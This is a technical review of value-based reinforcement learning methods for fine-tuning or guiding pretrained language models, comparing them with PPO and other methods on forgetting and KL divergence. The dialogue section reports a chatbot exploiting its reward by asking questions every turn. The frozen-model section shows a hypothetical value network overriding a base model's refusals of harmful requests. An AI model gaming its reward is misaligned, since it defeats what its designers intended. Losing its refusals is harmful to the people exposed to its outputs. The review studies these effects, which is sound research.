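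*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents a method that aims to learn a lower bound on the true values. According to the tutorial, the resulting estimates tend to be far too low. For an assistant that should keep its existing behaviour, estimates that are too low are usually safer than ones that are too high, because the policy stays with actions in the data. But low estimates can also stop the model from finding a good answer that the data lack.

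A common version of CQL replaces the first average with a soft maximum over all actions:

λ · (log Σ_a exp Q(s,a) − Q(s,a_data))

This is λ times the supervised fine-tuning loss of a model that uses its Q-values as scores. The penalty therefore trains the policy to imitate the dataset. If the dataset consists of the base model's own answers, imitation helps preserve the base model. If the answers come from people or another model, CQL pulls the policy towards those sources, and phrases that the base model often used but that are missing from the data will lose value. A KL penalty towards the base model avoids this problem because it compares the two policies directly.

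### Early tests on pretrained sequence models

*Sequence Tutor*, the 2016 melody experiment by Jaques and colleagues, tested three ways to include the base model in value-based training. The Q version added the base model's log-probability to the reward and kept the ordinary maximum. The Ψ version used the same reward with a soft maximum. The G version learned values without the current note's log-probability, then multiplied the base model's probabilities back in when choosing a note.

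In theory, Ψ and G have the same best policy, because Ψ equals G plus the base model's log-probability. But the trained models behaved very differently. G often played out of key, while Ψ did so for only 0.6% of its notes. None of G's melodies began on the tonic, the home note of the key, compared with 28.7% of Ψ's. Training therefore isn't guaranteed to find the policy that a base-weighted formula describes.

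The value networks' initial weights may explain part of the gap. Jaques and colleagues copied them from the base model before training. If the G network's first outputs are the base model's scores, multiplying by the base probabilities a second time squares them. In the three-answer example, that would raise W from 60% to 78% before any learning.

The base model also had little influence where the rewards were large. Jaques and colleagues divided the rewards by 0.5, which corresponds to β = 0.5, and subtracted 100 each time a melody repeated a note excessively. At the optimum, this penalty multiplies the odds of the note by e^−200, which is too small a factor for any ordinary preference in the base model to offset. The share of notes in excessively repeated segments fell from 63.3% to 0.03% or less. Jaques and colleagues wanted this change, and listeners preferred the melodies from all three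 versions to those from the base model. But an equally strong penalty based on a mistaken rule would have removed a good pattern just as thoroughly.

A second experiment used Ψ to generate drug-like molecules as strings of characters. The share of valid molecules rose from 30.3% to 35.8%. The average drug-likeness score fell from 0.678 to 0.417, even though the reward included that score. The model had shifted towards simpler molecules with more carbon atoms. Carbon was already very likely under the base model, so the penalty did little to discourage the shift.

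Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, ran the test on conversation. They started from a recurrent chatbot with a vocabulary of 20,000 words and trained Q-networks on 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 earlier chatbots. They rewarded signs of enjoyment, such as positive sentiment, laughter and longer conversations, as well as questions from the chatbot. Ninety crowd workers then talked to the trained chatbots and rated them on seven-point scales.

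Without a KL penalty, the chatbot moved away from the pretrained model quickly and continuously. It learned to ask a question in every turn and to fill all 30 available tokens, often with implausible phrases such as "where did you say to me?" Its average fluency rating was 2.36. Adding the penalty raised fluency to 3.24 with the ordinary maximum and 3.73 with the soft maximum. As a group, the penalised versions also had significantly higher total ratings. Both the penalised and unpenalised networks started from pretrained weights, so pretraining alone did not preserve the model's language.

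The comparison also included a method that samples candidate words from the pretrained model and picks the one with the highest Q-value. With ten candidates, a word's probability can rise at most tenfold, which should limit rare words. The method still received the lowest total rating, 10.58 against 11.91 for the unpenalised version, although the margins of error overlap. Jaques and colleagues explain that the Q-network had drifted, so its values for ordinary language had become unrealistic and it picked poor words even from the limited set of candidates.

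The penalised chatbots drew more of the rewarded reactions from people than the pretrained model did, but their quality ratings were no better. The penalty therefore limited damage, but there is little reason to think that the training improved conversation overall. The experiment also does not show that Q-learning caused the damage, because all the trained versions were value-based and a policy gradient without a penalty could have exploited the reward for questions too.

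### Greedy choices that keep changing

A greedy policy can also be unstable from one update to the next. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often the highest-valued action changes during training on 15 Atari games. After a single update, it changed in about 9% of states for Double DQN and about 6% for R2D2, a recurrent agent with a much larger batch size. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take for the action to change in 10% of states, the median answer was 1,000. Even late in training, when scores had stopped improving, each update changed the action in about 5% of states.

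Small gaps between action values explain part of the churn. If the best action is worth 0.80 and the next best 0.79, a tiny shift in the network's outputs can reverse their order. A training method that widens these gaps reduced churn substantially. Churn stayed high when the dataset was fixed or when bootstrapped targets were replaced with the rewards received, but it fell sharply when only the network's last layer was trained. Schaul and colleagues conclude that churn comes mainly from noisy updates to a deep network, where each update can change the outputs for every state.

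Much of this churn doesn't reduce reward. In Catch, a game small enough to calculate exact values, most late changes happened in states where several actions were equally good, as in the choice between A and B. A language model makes many similar choices about tone and phrasing that don't affect a reward for correct answers, so a greedy policy could keep changing them while its test scores held steady. This is an extrapolation from agents that learned from scratch and chose among at most 18 actions, and fine-tuning a large model usually involves much smaller steps.

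Policy-gradient training also produces churn. In a preliminary test, Schaul and colleagues found comparable changes in an actor-critic agent, which trains a policy alongside a value function. Tang and Berseth later found churn in both Double DQN and PPO (*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, 2024). In Double DQN, unintended value changes accumulated across updates and caused more greedy actions to switch. PPO's clipping checks the probability ratio only in the current batch's states, so an update can push the policy past the limit in other states.

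Tang and Berseth reduced churn in both methods by penalising changes to the network's outputs on a separate batch. Scores also rose on most tasks, so at least some of the churn had been harmful. But their penalty compares the network with its own previous version, so it does not tie the network to a base model.

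## Storing action values in a pretrained network's weights

A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token, while Q-learning needs an estimate of the reward that will follow each one. A developer fine-tuning a pretrained model with Q-learning must therefore decide where in the network to store these estimates, called action values. This decision affects how much of the base model's behaviour survives at the start of training and how easily the updates disturb it.

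### Why the model's scores are not action values

Before a language model computes probabilities, it gives each token a raw score ℓ(s,a), known as a logit. The softmax then gives

log π(a|s) = ℓ(s,a) − v(s), where v(s) = log Σ_a exp ℓ(s,a)

The term v(s) measures the overall level of the logits in state s. Adding 5 to every logit raises v(s) by 5 but leaves every probability unchanged. The pretraining loss depends only on the probabilities, so pretraining doesn't determine this level. In a Q-function, the level must be right because the values in one state become the training target for the previous token.

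Differences between logits also don't correspond to differences in reward. When the question is whether 91 is prime, the base model gives "No" a probability of 0.6 and "Yes" 0.4, so their logits differ by 0.41, but their action values differ by 1. If a developer used the logits as Q-values in the base-weighted Boltzmann policy at β = 0.1, the policy would be the base model's probabilities raised to the eleventh power and rescaled. The probability of "No" would rise from 60% to 99% before any training.

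### A new output layer

Implicit language Q-learning (ILQL, 2022) stores action values in new output layers called value heads. It trains these heads on a fixed dataset, with a conservative penalty against overestimation, and then uses their values to guide a language model's choice of tokens.

In *Q-SFT*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024) argue that this approach wastes part of the pretraining. A new head starts from random weights, so the Q-function keeps the pretrained network's internal representations but discards the probabilities the network learned. They also argue that regression towards constantly changing targets becomes unstable in large networks. They offer both as hypotheses for why Q-learning had often done worse than plain supervised fine-tuning in earlier tests on language tasks.

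The first objection applies more to the Q-function than to the finished system, because ILQL still uses a language model's probabilities when it generates text. But it has to learn the values from scratch. If the new head shares its lower layers with the language model, large early errors in the head can also change those layers.

### Probabilities that stand for values

Q-SFT avoids the new head by training the model's existing token probabilities to approximate action values. It assumes that rewards are not negative and that the total reward never exceeds 1, so values and probabilities have the same range. For each token a in the dataset, Hong and colleagues compute a target

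w = r + γ · max_a′ [p(a′|s′) / π_data(a′|s′)]

where p is the model in training and π_data is the policy that produced the dataset. They then minimise a weighted version of the usual supervised loss:

−w · log p(a|s) − (1 − w)/(N − 1) · Σ_{b≠a} log p(b|s)

N is the size of the vocabulary. The loss is the same as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning on token a if w is 1, and it spreads the probability evenly over all the other tokens if w is 0. On average, a token that makes up 10% of the data and has a target of 1 ends with a probability of about 10%. The target therefore divides by π_data to recover the value of 1.

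The main theorem states that the trained probabilities lie between two limits:

Q*(s,a) ≥ p(a|s) ≥ Q*(s,a) · π_data(a|s)

It applies to states in the dataset and to actions whose true value is at least 1/(N − 1). The second condition is necessary because spreading part of the probability evenly across tokens gives even a token with zero value a small positive probability.

The table applies the loss to the earlier example of two correct answers, A and B, and a wrong answer, W. Each answer is a single token, the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, and the data match the base model's probabilities.

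| Answer | Share of data | True value | Trained p | Final policy, κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| B | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| W | 0.60 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| All other tokens together | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Sampling directly from p would produce a random token 60% of the time. Q-SFT therefore trains a second copy of the pretrained model on the same dataset with ordinary supervised fine-tuning and combines the two when it generates text:

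π(a|s) ∝ π_SFT(a|s) · exp(κ · p(a|s))

A larger κ gives the values more influence. With κ = 10, shown in the last column of the table, A is 22 times as likely as B, up from three times in the data, although both are worth 1. The conservative estimate already includes how often each answer occurs, so that frequency affects the final policy twice. With exact values in place of p, the ratio would stay at 3. Q-SFT can therefore make less common correct answers even less likely, as the plain policy gradient does.

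Very rare tokens cause a different problem in longer answers. In the example, each unused token gets a probability of about 0.000012. If such a token had a probability of one in a million under π_data, the ratio in the target for the previous token would be 12, and the maximum would select it even though no true value can exceed 1. For the bound to hold over several tokens, the maximum has to exclude such tokens or cap the ratio.

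The supervised copy in the final policy also keeps Q-SFT close to its dataset rather than to the original base model. If the dataset contains poor or unusual text, the copy learns to imitate that text before the values have any effect.

Hong and colleagues tested Q-SFT mostly on GPT-2 medium, a model with 345 million parameters. In Twenty Questions, where the player loses one point for each wrong question, Q-SFT scored −13.1, ILQL −14.2 and supervised fine-tuning −17.3. On a simulated shopping site, Q-SFT scored 0.63, against 0.57 for another value-based method. With a larger model that also processes images, it beat ILQL on all six types of household task, for example by 39% to 28% at picking up and placing objects. Their chess, Wordle and robot experiments started from random weights, so they provide no evidence about what happens to pretrained knowledge.

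To test the effect of pretraining, Hong and colleagues trained ILQL and Q-SFT on only 10% of the Twenty Questions data, using GPT-2 models of three sizes. Q-SFT's lead was significant with the larger models, which they take as evidence that Q-SFT retains more pretrained knowledge. Its higher score on the training task suggests that Q-SFT makes better use of that knowledge, but the experiment did not test whether the models could still do other tasks.

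### A test with nothing to learn

If the raw logits themselves serve as the Q-function, one network can generate text without a second copy. Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025), in *ShiQ*, start from the same token-level equation as Rafailov and colleagues. With βℓ in place of Q, it reads

βℓ(s,a) = r(s,a) + β · log π_base(a|s) + γβ · v(s′)

A simple way to train the model is to minimise the squared difference between the two sides. At the exact solution, an ordinary softmax over the logits gives the optimal policy for reward minus the KL penalty.

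Clavier and colleagues check this loss with a reward of zero everywhere. The base model is then already optimal, so training should leave it alone. A policy gradient does so on average. But if the logits start at the base model's own values, the squared error for each token is

β² · (γ · v_base(s′) − v_base(s))²

which is usually not zero. Pretraining left the level v_base(s) arbitrary, and this loss tries to correct it. If every logit in a state moved by the same amount, the probabilities would be unaffected. In practice, each training example changes the logit of the token it contains, so common tokens move first.

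Suppose the logits for "No" and "Yes" are 11.49 and 11.08, so v_base is 12. The answer ends after one token, so there is no next state, and the loss lowers both logits by 12. If 60% of the answers in the data are "No", its logit falls faster. With exact gradients and separately adjustable logits, the probability of "No" drops from 60% to about 20% before returning to 60%. A developer who stopped training halfway would have a damaged model, even though the reward contained no information.

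The damage is worse for tokens missing from the data, because nothing lowers their logits. A token that began with a probability of one in a million would end at about 14%, and a real vocabulary has thousands of such tokens. A neural network would probably reduce the damage by lowering many logits together, but the loss does not guarantee this.

The fix is to subtract v_base(s) from the logits in every state before inserting them into the equation. This changes no probabilities, and the equation becomes

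β · (ℓ(s,a) − ℓ_base(s,a)) = r(s,a) + γβ · (v(s′) − v_base(s′))

Both differences are zero at the start of training. If the reward is zero, no token in any dataset produces an error, so the model doesn't change. Clavier and colleagues prove that the optimal policy is the same as before. They call the method ShiQ, for "shifted Q".

Even with the shift, some uninformative rewards can change the model during training. If "No" and "Yes" both earned a reward of 1, the best policy would again be the base model. At β = 0.1, though, the shifted equation requires both logits to rise by 10. "No" would rise faster and reach about 87% before falling back to 60%. A policy gradient would make no change on average. In this example, subtracting the average reward before training would solve the problem.

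ShiQ also changes how the reward reaches earlier tokens. With a one-step target, the score at the end of an answer moves back by about one token per update, so it would take hundreds of updates to reach the start of a long answer. ShiQ instead sums the equation from each token to the end. For an answer y with a final score R, the error at position t is

R − β · log[π(y_≥t) / π_base(y_≥t)] − β · (v(s_t) − v_base(s_t))

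where y_≥t is the rest of the answer from that position. This builds on a result by Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*. They showed that the optimal policy and its values satisfy such a relation along any sequence of actions, whichever policy produced it. ShiQ can therefore learn from old answers without weighting them by probability ratios.

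ShiQ is guaranteed to find the optimal policy only if the dataset includes every answer the base model could give, which no finite dataset does. For the missing answers, the outcome depends on how the network generalises from the answers it was trained on.

### A Q-function built from the policy

KL-regularised Q-learning, or KLQ, takes a more direct route to a good starting point. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, define the Q-function in terms of the policy:

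Q(s,a) = β · log[π(a|s) / π_base(a|s)] + V(s)

The language model supplies π, and a small new head supplies V. Before training, π equals π_base, so the logarithm of their ratio is zero and every token in a state has the same action value. The model therefore starts out generating text exactly as the base model does, even though the head for V has random weights. ILQL's randomly initialized head, by contrast, has to learn a separate value for every token.

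KLQ samples answers from the current model, estimates the return for each token and trains Q towards that estimate with a squared-error loss. The estimates mix the final score with the model's value predictions for later tokens. Because π is part of Q, fitting the values also updates the policy. If a token turns out better than Q predicted, its probability tends to rise.

Brown and colleagues prove that these updates match a modified form of PPO. Suppose each round moves the action values a fraction α of the way from their old estimates Q_k to the new returns G:

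Q_{k+1} = (1 − α) · Q_k + α · G

A Q-function of this form always corresponds to the base-weighted Boltzmann policy, so the next policy is

π_{k+1} ∝ π_k^(1−α) · π_base^α · exp(α · G/β)

The same policy maximises the expected advantage minus two KL penalties, one towards the base model with weight β and one towards the previous policy with weight β(1 − α)/α. The proof connects KLQ to the variant of PPO that uses a penalty towards the previous policy instead of clipping.

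The match is not exact, because standard PPO with a penalty measures the divergence from the previous policy in the opposite direction and trains V on a slightly different target. The proof also assumes that every round fits the values perfectly. In their experiments, Brown and colleagues set α = 1, which makes the weight on the previous policy zero, and compared KLQ with clipped PPO. The theorem therefore explains why the methods are related but does not imply that the two tested algorithms behave identically.

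The idea goes back to the equivalence between soft Q-learning and policy gradients that Schulman and colleagues proved in 2017. They write Q in the same form, so the squared error for one answer with reward r has the gradient

(Q − r) · (β · ∇log π + ∇V)

The ∇log π term produces the policy-gradient part of the update, and the ∇V term the value part. An error in V that is the same for every token does not affect the policy, because ∇log π averages to zero over the policy's own samples.

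The equivalence requires on-policy data, so it no longer holds after the first gradient step on a batch. KLQ takes several steps per batch and therefore, as Brown and colleagues point out, does not reduce to a simple policy gradient.

The difference matters more when the data don't come from the current policy. Suppose all tokens in a state are equally good but V is too low. Minimizing the squared error then raises the probability of tokens that are more common in the data than in the current policy, as supervised fine-tuning would. If V is too high, it lowers the probability of those same tokens. In both cases the error in V changes the policy when no change is needed. This effect should be small in KLQ, where the samples are only a few steps old, but it could be much larger with a dataset written by people or another model.

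### What the comparisons measured

The KLQ experiments are close to the controlled comparison needed to study forgetting. Brown and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, to summarise Reddit posts and to reply helpfully and harmlessly in conversations. For each task, KLQ and PPO started from the same fine-tuned model, used the same reward model, and trained on 75,000 episodes of answers that the current model generated.

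The two methods reached similar rewards on both datasets. When Brown and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty and plotted final reward against distance from the starting model, they again found very similar results, and they attribute most of the remaining differences to noise. This is direct evidence against the idea that every value-based method moves further from its base model than a policy gradient does. However, it covers only one small model and a value-based method that is explicitly tied to the base model and doesn't choose tokens greedily.

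Another language model judged KLQ's answers better than PPO's at every penalty strength, but the test used only 32 prompts per dataset. The judge compared each pair of answers in both orders, so the 64 verdicts per setting were not independent, and even the 80% confidence intervals were wide. The result justifies a larger test but isn't good evidence that KLQ preserves more than PPO.

Clavier and colleagues used a larger model, with seven billion parameters, and fixed datasets. They compared ShiQ with contrastive policy gradient, which can learn from old data by comparing the scores of two answers to the same prompt. On data about helpful and harmless replies, the two methods reached similar rewards and similar KL divergence from the base model, though ShiQ did not need paired answers. In this test, learning action values from off-policy data did not cause more drift than a policy gradient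 designed for such data.

ShiQ did better on a benchmark in which the model calls software functions over several turns of conversation. Clavier and colleagues explain that ShiQ can use where each reward occurs, while the other methods learn only from the total. It had the same advantage in a small grid world where an agent could collect one reward on the way to another, and only ShiQ consistently found both.

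Mathematics provides a comparison with both PPO and GRPO. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, also use the logits as Q-values, but their method, TBRM, computes a single squared error for the whole answer. Adding up the token-level errors cancels the values at intermediate positions and leaves

log[π(y|x) / π_base(y|x)] + v(x) − R/β

for a prompt x and an answer y. In this form, an unchanged base model with zero reward still has an error of v(x). The arbitrary level of the logits therefore still enters, but once per answer instead of at every token.

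Yuan and colleagues tested TBRM on six mathematics benchmarks, where it scored an average of 1.3 percentage points higher than GRPO. It also beat PPO under comparable conditions, with 22.5% less training time and 33% less GPU memory. Trained with TBRM, the seven-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved up to 30.5% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, a competition for American school students. Yuan and colleagues also prove that the method approaches the best KL-penalised policy even when the data come from another policy, if the network can represent the solution.

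These results show that value-based training can compete with the usual methods on the tasks the model is trained on. They provide little evidence about forgetting, because the tests covered only those tasks. Brown and colleagues tested summaries and dialogue, Clavier and colleagues tested dialogue and function calls, and Yuan and colleagues tested mathematics. None of these comparisons measured whether the model had lost unrelated knowledge, changed which requests it refuses, or become less well calibrated.

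Brown et al. and Clavier et al. measured KL only on prompts like those in training, so their measurements only partly close the gap.

### When the model also produces its own training targets

Researchers have reported forgetting in two methods that express action values in words. *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains a language model to write an evaluation of each move instead of estimating a number. The model quickly overfitted to moves from the latest round of training and forgot how to evaluate moves from only a few rounds earlier. Combining data from several recent rounds made training more stable.

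The same system also produced unfounded evaluations for moves it had not seen, which led the policy to choose badly. The remedy was to consider only moves that the current policy was likely to sample. *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning* compares this restriction to a KL penalty. The restriction limits sudden jumps to unusual moves but does not stop the network from forgetting.

The more severe case comes from Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Actor-Critic*. Their method trains one language model to act in tasks such as customer service and to criticise its own actions. The same weights perform four jobs, each with a different prompt:

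- The policy chooses an action.
- The critic predicts what will happen next and judges whether the action was a good one.
- The backup combines the observed next step with a predicted future to write a training target for the critic.
- The refiner rewrites the action in light of the criticism, which gives the policy a better action to imitate.

Training directly improves only the policy and the critic. The backup and the refiner rely on the model's existing ability to follow instructions, and the model became worse at following their prompts as its weights changed. Hong and colleagues report that catastrophic forgetting eventually appeared in all their training runs and drove the training score to zero.

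The design plausibly explains why the collapse was so complete. The critic trains on worse evaluations when the backup gets worse, and the policy imitates worse actions when the refiner does. Both kinds of training change the shared weights again, which can further degrade the next set of targets. The backup uses a slowly updated copy of the model, but that copy moves 0.5% of the way towards the current weights at every update, so it eventually degrades too.

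The collapse is weak evidence about Q-learning in general, because the method has no numerical Q-function and does not pick the highest-valued token from the vocabulary. It updates the policy by supervised fine-tuning on the refined actions, and its standard version has no penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. A policy-gradient system that used its own changing weights to generate its training targets could enter a similar cycle.

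Hong and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding two KL penalties. One keeps the model's backup outputs close to those of the initial model, and the other does the same for the refiner. These penalties protect the abilities that training depends on, which a penalty on the policy's answers alone might not do. The model could then train for longer, but its final performance did not improve much. Their standard method omits the penalties and stops training before forgetting becomes noticeable.

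The published scores come from those shortened runs. With QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, the method completed 56% of retail customer-service tasks, against 52% for PPO and 49% for GRPO. All three were used to train the model on retail tasks only. On airline tasks they scored 43%, 41% and 39% respectively, so the method's training carried over to a related setting at least as well as PPO's did. Without an airline score for QwQ-32B before this training, it is unclear whether any of the three methods reduced its ability there.

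A frozen copy of the initial model could write the backup and refiner outputs instead. This would take more memory, and the copy could not learn to write better targets, but later training could not weaken its ability to follow the two prompts.

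## Value functions that guide a frozen model

A developer can also leave the pretrained weights unchanged and store the action values in a second network, called a value network. At each step, the base model produces next-token probabilities, and the value network gives each candidate token a score, Q(s,a). The system then samples from the base-weighted Boltzmann policy, which multiplies each base probability by exp(Q(s,a)/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

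The value network can be much smaller than the model it guides. In *Q♯*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) used one with a billion parameters to guide a model with 70 billion.

### What stays in the weights

Training the value network cannot erase anything from the base model, and switching the network off restores the original behaviour exactly. A developer can also change β after training, whereas a model tuned with PPO needs a new training run for each setting. Guidance needs only the base model's output probabilities, so it works without access to the weights. Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, guided GPT-3.5 through its public interface and raised its success rate at using a home-search tool from 62.8% to 84.5%. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) also treats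 adapting a model available only through its outputs as a KL-regularised problem.

Users see only the combined output, however, and that output can lose behaviors the weights still contain. Suppose a base model refuses a harmful request 99% of the time, and a value network trained to reward helpfulness gives compliance a value of 1 and refusal a value of 0. At β = 0.1, the guided system complies 99.6% of the time, even though the base model is unchanged.

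Freezing the weights is also a separate choice from learning values. *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding* (2026) freezes a language model and uses policy gradients to train a small adapter that controls how the model samples each token. This also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so an advantage that comes from freezing is not evidence for value-based learning.

### Scoring tokens by the base model's own success rate

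*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) and Value Augmented Sampling (Han and colleagues) both define a token's value as the average reward if the base model writes the rest of the answer by itself. If the base model completes a proof correctly in 30% of attempts after a certain token, that token has a value of 0.3.

The base model never changes, so the quantity the value network has to learn stays fixed. The simplest training method is to sample many answers from the base model and train the network to predict the final score from each partial answer. Mudgal and colleagues also train a version with a Bellman target, which averages the value estimates for the possible next tokens, weighted by the base model's probabilities, instead of taking the maximum.

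Both groups compared guidance with PPO. Mudgal and colleagues used a small PaLM 2 model and plotted reward against KL divergence. Token-by-token guidance gained more reward than PPO at the same divergence when the reward favoured longer replies, but it offered little improvement over the other methods when the reward favoured helpful and harmless replies.

A blockwise version did much better on helpfulness. The base model samples K continuations of, say, 32 tokens, and the system keeps the one with the highest value. This can raise the probability of any block at most K-fold. The blockwise version clearly beat PPO at the same divergence.

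Han and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter Llama models to summarise articles. On average, GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the value-guided summaries to those from PPO 60% of the time. Their dialogue experiment is less informative about PPO because PPO stayed unstable even after they tried more than 20 combinations of settings.

Han and colleagues also ran one of the few direct tests of retention. They adapted a model to helpful and harmless dialogue in two ways, once with value guidance and once with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which changes the model's weights using pairs of better and worse answers. The two adapted systems had equal win rates on dialogue. On multiple-choice medical questions, the original model scored 33.8%, the value-guided system 31.1% and the DPO model 25.9%.

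The base model's probabilities did not change, so the guided system's loss of 2.7 points must come from the value network's scores for the answer labels. Switching off the value network would recover those points, but the DPO model has no separate network to switch off. The original model's score shows little knowledge of this material, however, since guessing among four options gives 25%. DPO is also not a standard policy-gradient method, and the test does not separate the effect of learning values from the effect of freezing the weights.

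### Learning the optimal value from finished answers

Controlled Decoding computes its values as if the base model will write the rest of the answer unguided, but guidance continues at every later token. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their formula is optimal only for an objective that treats each token separately. Han and colleagues present the formula as the solution to the full KL-constrained problem, but it is not the solution in general.

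Q♯ uses the value of continuing with the best guided policy. Learning that value seems to require bootstrapping, because the best choice now depends on the best choices later. For text generation, a short derivation removes this dependence. The value of a state is again the soft maximum

V(s) = β · log Σ_a π_base(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/β)

Adding a token to a text always gives the same next state, so Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′). Substituting this and taking exponentials gives

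exp(V(s)/β) = Σ_a π_base(a|s) · exp(r(s,a)/β) · exp(V(s′)/β)

The same equation holds for V(s′), for the state after it, and so on to the end of the answer. Repeated substitution leaves

exp(V(s)/β) = E_base[exp(R/β) | s]

where R is the total reward still to come. The right-hand side is an average over answers that the base model writes on its own. The optimal value is therefore a fixed property of the base model, and a network can learn it by supervised prediction of how those answers turn out. If the next state were random, the average over next states would stay outside the exponential and the substitution would fail.

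With rewards of 0 or 1, the network needs to predict only p(s,a), the probability that the base model will finish correctly after token a. Then

Q(s,a) = β · log(1 − p + p · e^(1/β))

Zhou and colleagues train the network to classify answers as right or wrong, and one trained network works for every β. When the reward isn't simply right or wrong, the network predicts the whole distribution of outcomes. They also train it on mixed answers, in which the guided system writes the first part and the base model finishes. This keeps the predictions accurate on the kind of text that guidance produces.

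Controlled Decoding and Q♯ can use the same predicted p but apply it differently. Suppose two tokens lead to a correct answer with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. Controlled Decoding multiplies the odds of the first token over the second by 2.7 at β = 0.1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.01. Q♯ multiplies them by 1.2 in both cases. As β approaches zero, Q♯ approaches the base model's distribution over correct answers, which is the fully correct policy closest to the base model. Controlled Decoding approaches a greedy policy, and the small changes it makes to token odds accumulate over hundreds of tokens.

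### A tree in which the average misleads

Zhou and colleagues construct an example with two branches. The left branch always gives a reward of 0.1. On the right, the base model has a 0.05 probability of choosing an action with reward 1 and a 0.95 probability of choosing an action with reward 0. The average reward under the base model is 0.1 on the left and 0.05 on the right, so Controlled Decoding favors the left.

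At β = 0.1, the optimal value of the right branch is 0.1 · log(0.95 + 0.05 · e^10) = 0.70, so Q♯ gives the right branch the higher probability. The table assumes that the base model takes each branch half the time.

| Method | β | Chance of going left | Average reward | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 50% | 0.075 | 0 |
| Controlled Decoding | 0.1 | 62% | 0.44 | 1.16 |
| Controlled Decoding | 0.01 | 99% | 0.11 | 0.67 |
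| Q♯ | 0.1 | 0.2% | 0.997 | 3.65 |
| Q♯ | 0.01 | almost 0% | 1.00 | 3.69 |

Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 puts more weight on reward, yet Controlled Decoding's average reward falls from 0.44 to 0.11. Q♯ also reaches 0.44, at β ≈ 0.29, but with a KL divergence of 0.84 it stays closer to the base model than Controlled Decoding does at that reward.

Zhou and colleagues also argue that Controlled Decoding ends up further from the base model than Q♯ does if the base model rarely goes left. Their calculation includes only the divergence from the choice of branch. After going right, Q♯ also takes an action almost every time that the base model takes 5% of the time, which adds log 20, or 3.0, to its divergence. Controlled Decoding therefore ends up further away only if the base model goes left less than one-twentieth as often as it goes right.

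Choosing greedily instead of sampling can also do badly, even when the values are error-free. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives examples for greedy decoding and for beam search, which keeps several partial answers at once. This can happen whether the values are the base model's average reward or, at a positive β, the KL-regularised optimal value.

### Results on mathematics

Zhou and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. They used a one-billion-parameter value network and β = 0.1 for Q♯. The table shows accuracy with one answer per problem and, in brackets, the KL divergence from the base model.

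| Base model and test | Base model alone | Controlled Decoding | Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 69.1% | 77.8% (6.39) | 78.4% (2.65) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.9% | 84.5% (7.43) | 85.1% (3.67) |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 25.4% | 24.9% (15.27) | 27.1% (7.14) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 43.9% | 45.3% (26.8) | 46.7% (8.69) |

The two methods differ little in accuracy. The 1.4-point gap in the last row amounts to seven of the 500 MATH test problems. The difference in KL divergence is much larger. A system that always gave an answer the base model gives about once in 6,000 attempts would have a divergence of 8.69. For a divergence of 26.8, the base model would give that answer about once in 400 billion attempts. Two value-guided systems with the same frozen base model can therefore differ greatly in how much of its behaviour they keep.

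Even Q♯ is far from the exact optimum. With perfect values at β = 0.1, it would solve 99.6% of the time a problem that the base model solves 1% of the time, but it raised accuracy on MATH by only 2.8 points. Perfect values also could not produce a divergence from the base model above 6.7 on any problem with a reward of 0 or 1. The measured divergence was 8.69, which suggests that errors in the value network moved the system away from the base model without improving its answers, although the sampling settings may also have contributed.

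These experiments show that the definition of value matters. They did not include a policy-gradient method or test other abilities, so they do not show whether guidance retains more of the pretrained model's abilities than PPO or GRPO would.

### A faulty shortcut that fine-tuning kept

Zhou and colleagues compared value guidance with a policy gradient on a planning task where the base model had an undesirable habit. Bachmann and Nagarajan introduced the task in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024). It uses a star graph, in which several arms meet at a central node. The prompt lists the edges in random order and names the centre and a goal at the end of one arm. The model must write the path from the centre to the goal.

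The only hard choice is the first node after the centre, because each later node follows from the one before it. During training, the model sees the correct earlier nodes, so it quickly learns to look up the next edge. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) explains that this shortcut absorbs the supervision from every node except the first. The model ends up choosing an arm at random and following it to the end, so with five arms it is right 20% of the time.

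Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on 200,000 graphs until they had this shortcut, then fine-tuned them on another 200,000. They used graphs with two, three and five arms. The methods were:

- REINFORCE, with a reward of 1 for a correct path and −0.1 for a wrong one.
- DPO, on pairs of a correct path and a wrong path written by the model.
- RPO, a variant of DPO that also directly raises the probability of the correct path.
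- Q♯ and Controlled Decoding, with a value network trained to classify the same paths as correct or wrong.

REINFORCE and RPO kept the shortcut and did no better than choosing an arm at random. DPO lowered the probability of both correct and wrong paths, and its accuracy fell to zero. Both value-guided methods reached almost perfect accuracy on new graphs. They probably did equally well because, after the first node, the base model almost always succeeds on the right arm and fails on a wrong one, so the two definitions of value give nearly the same results.

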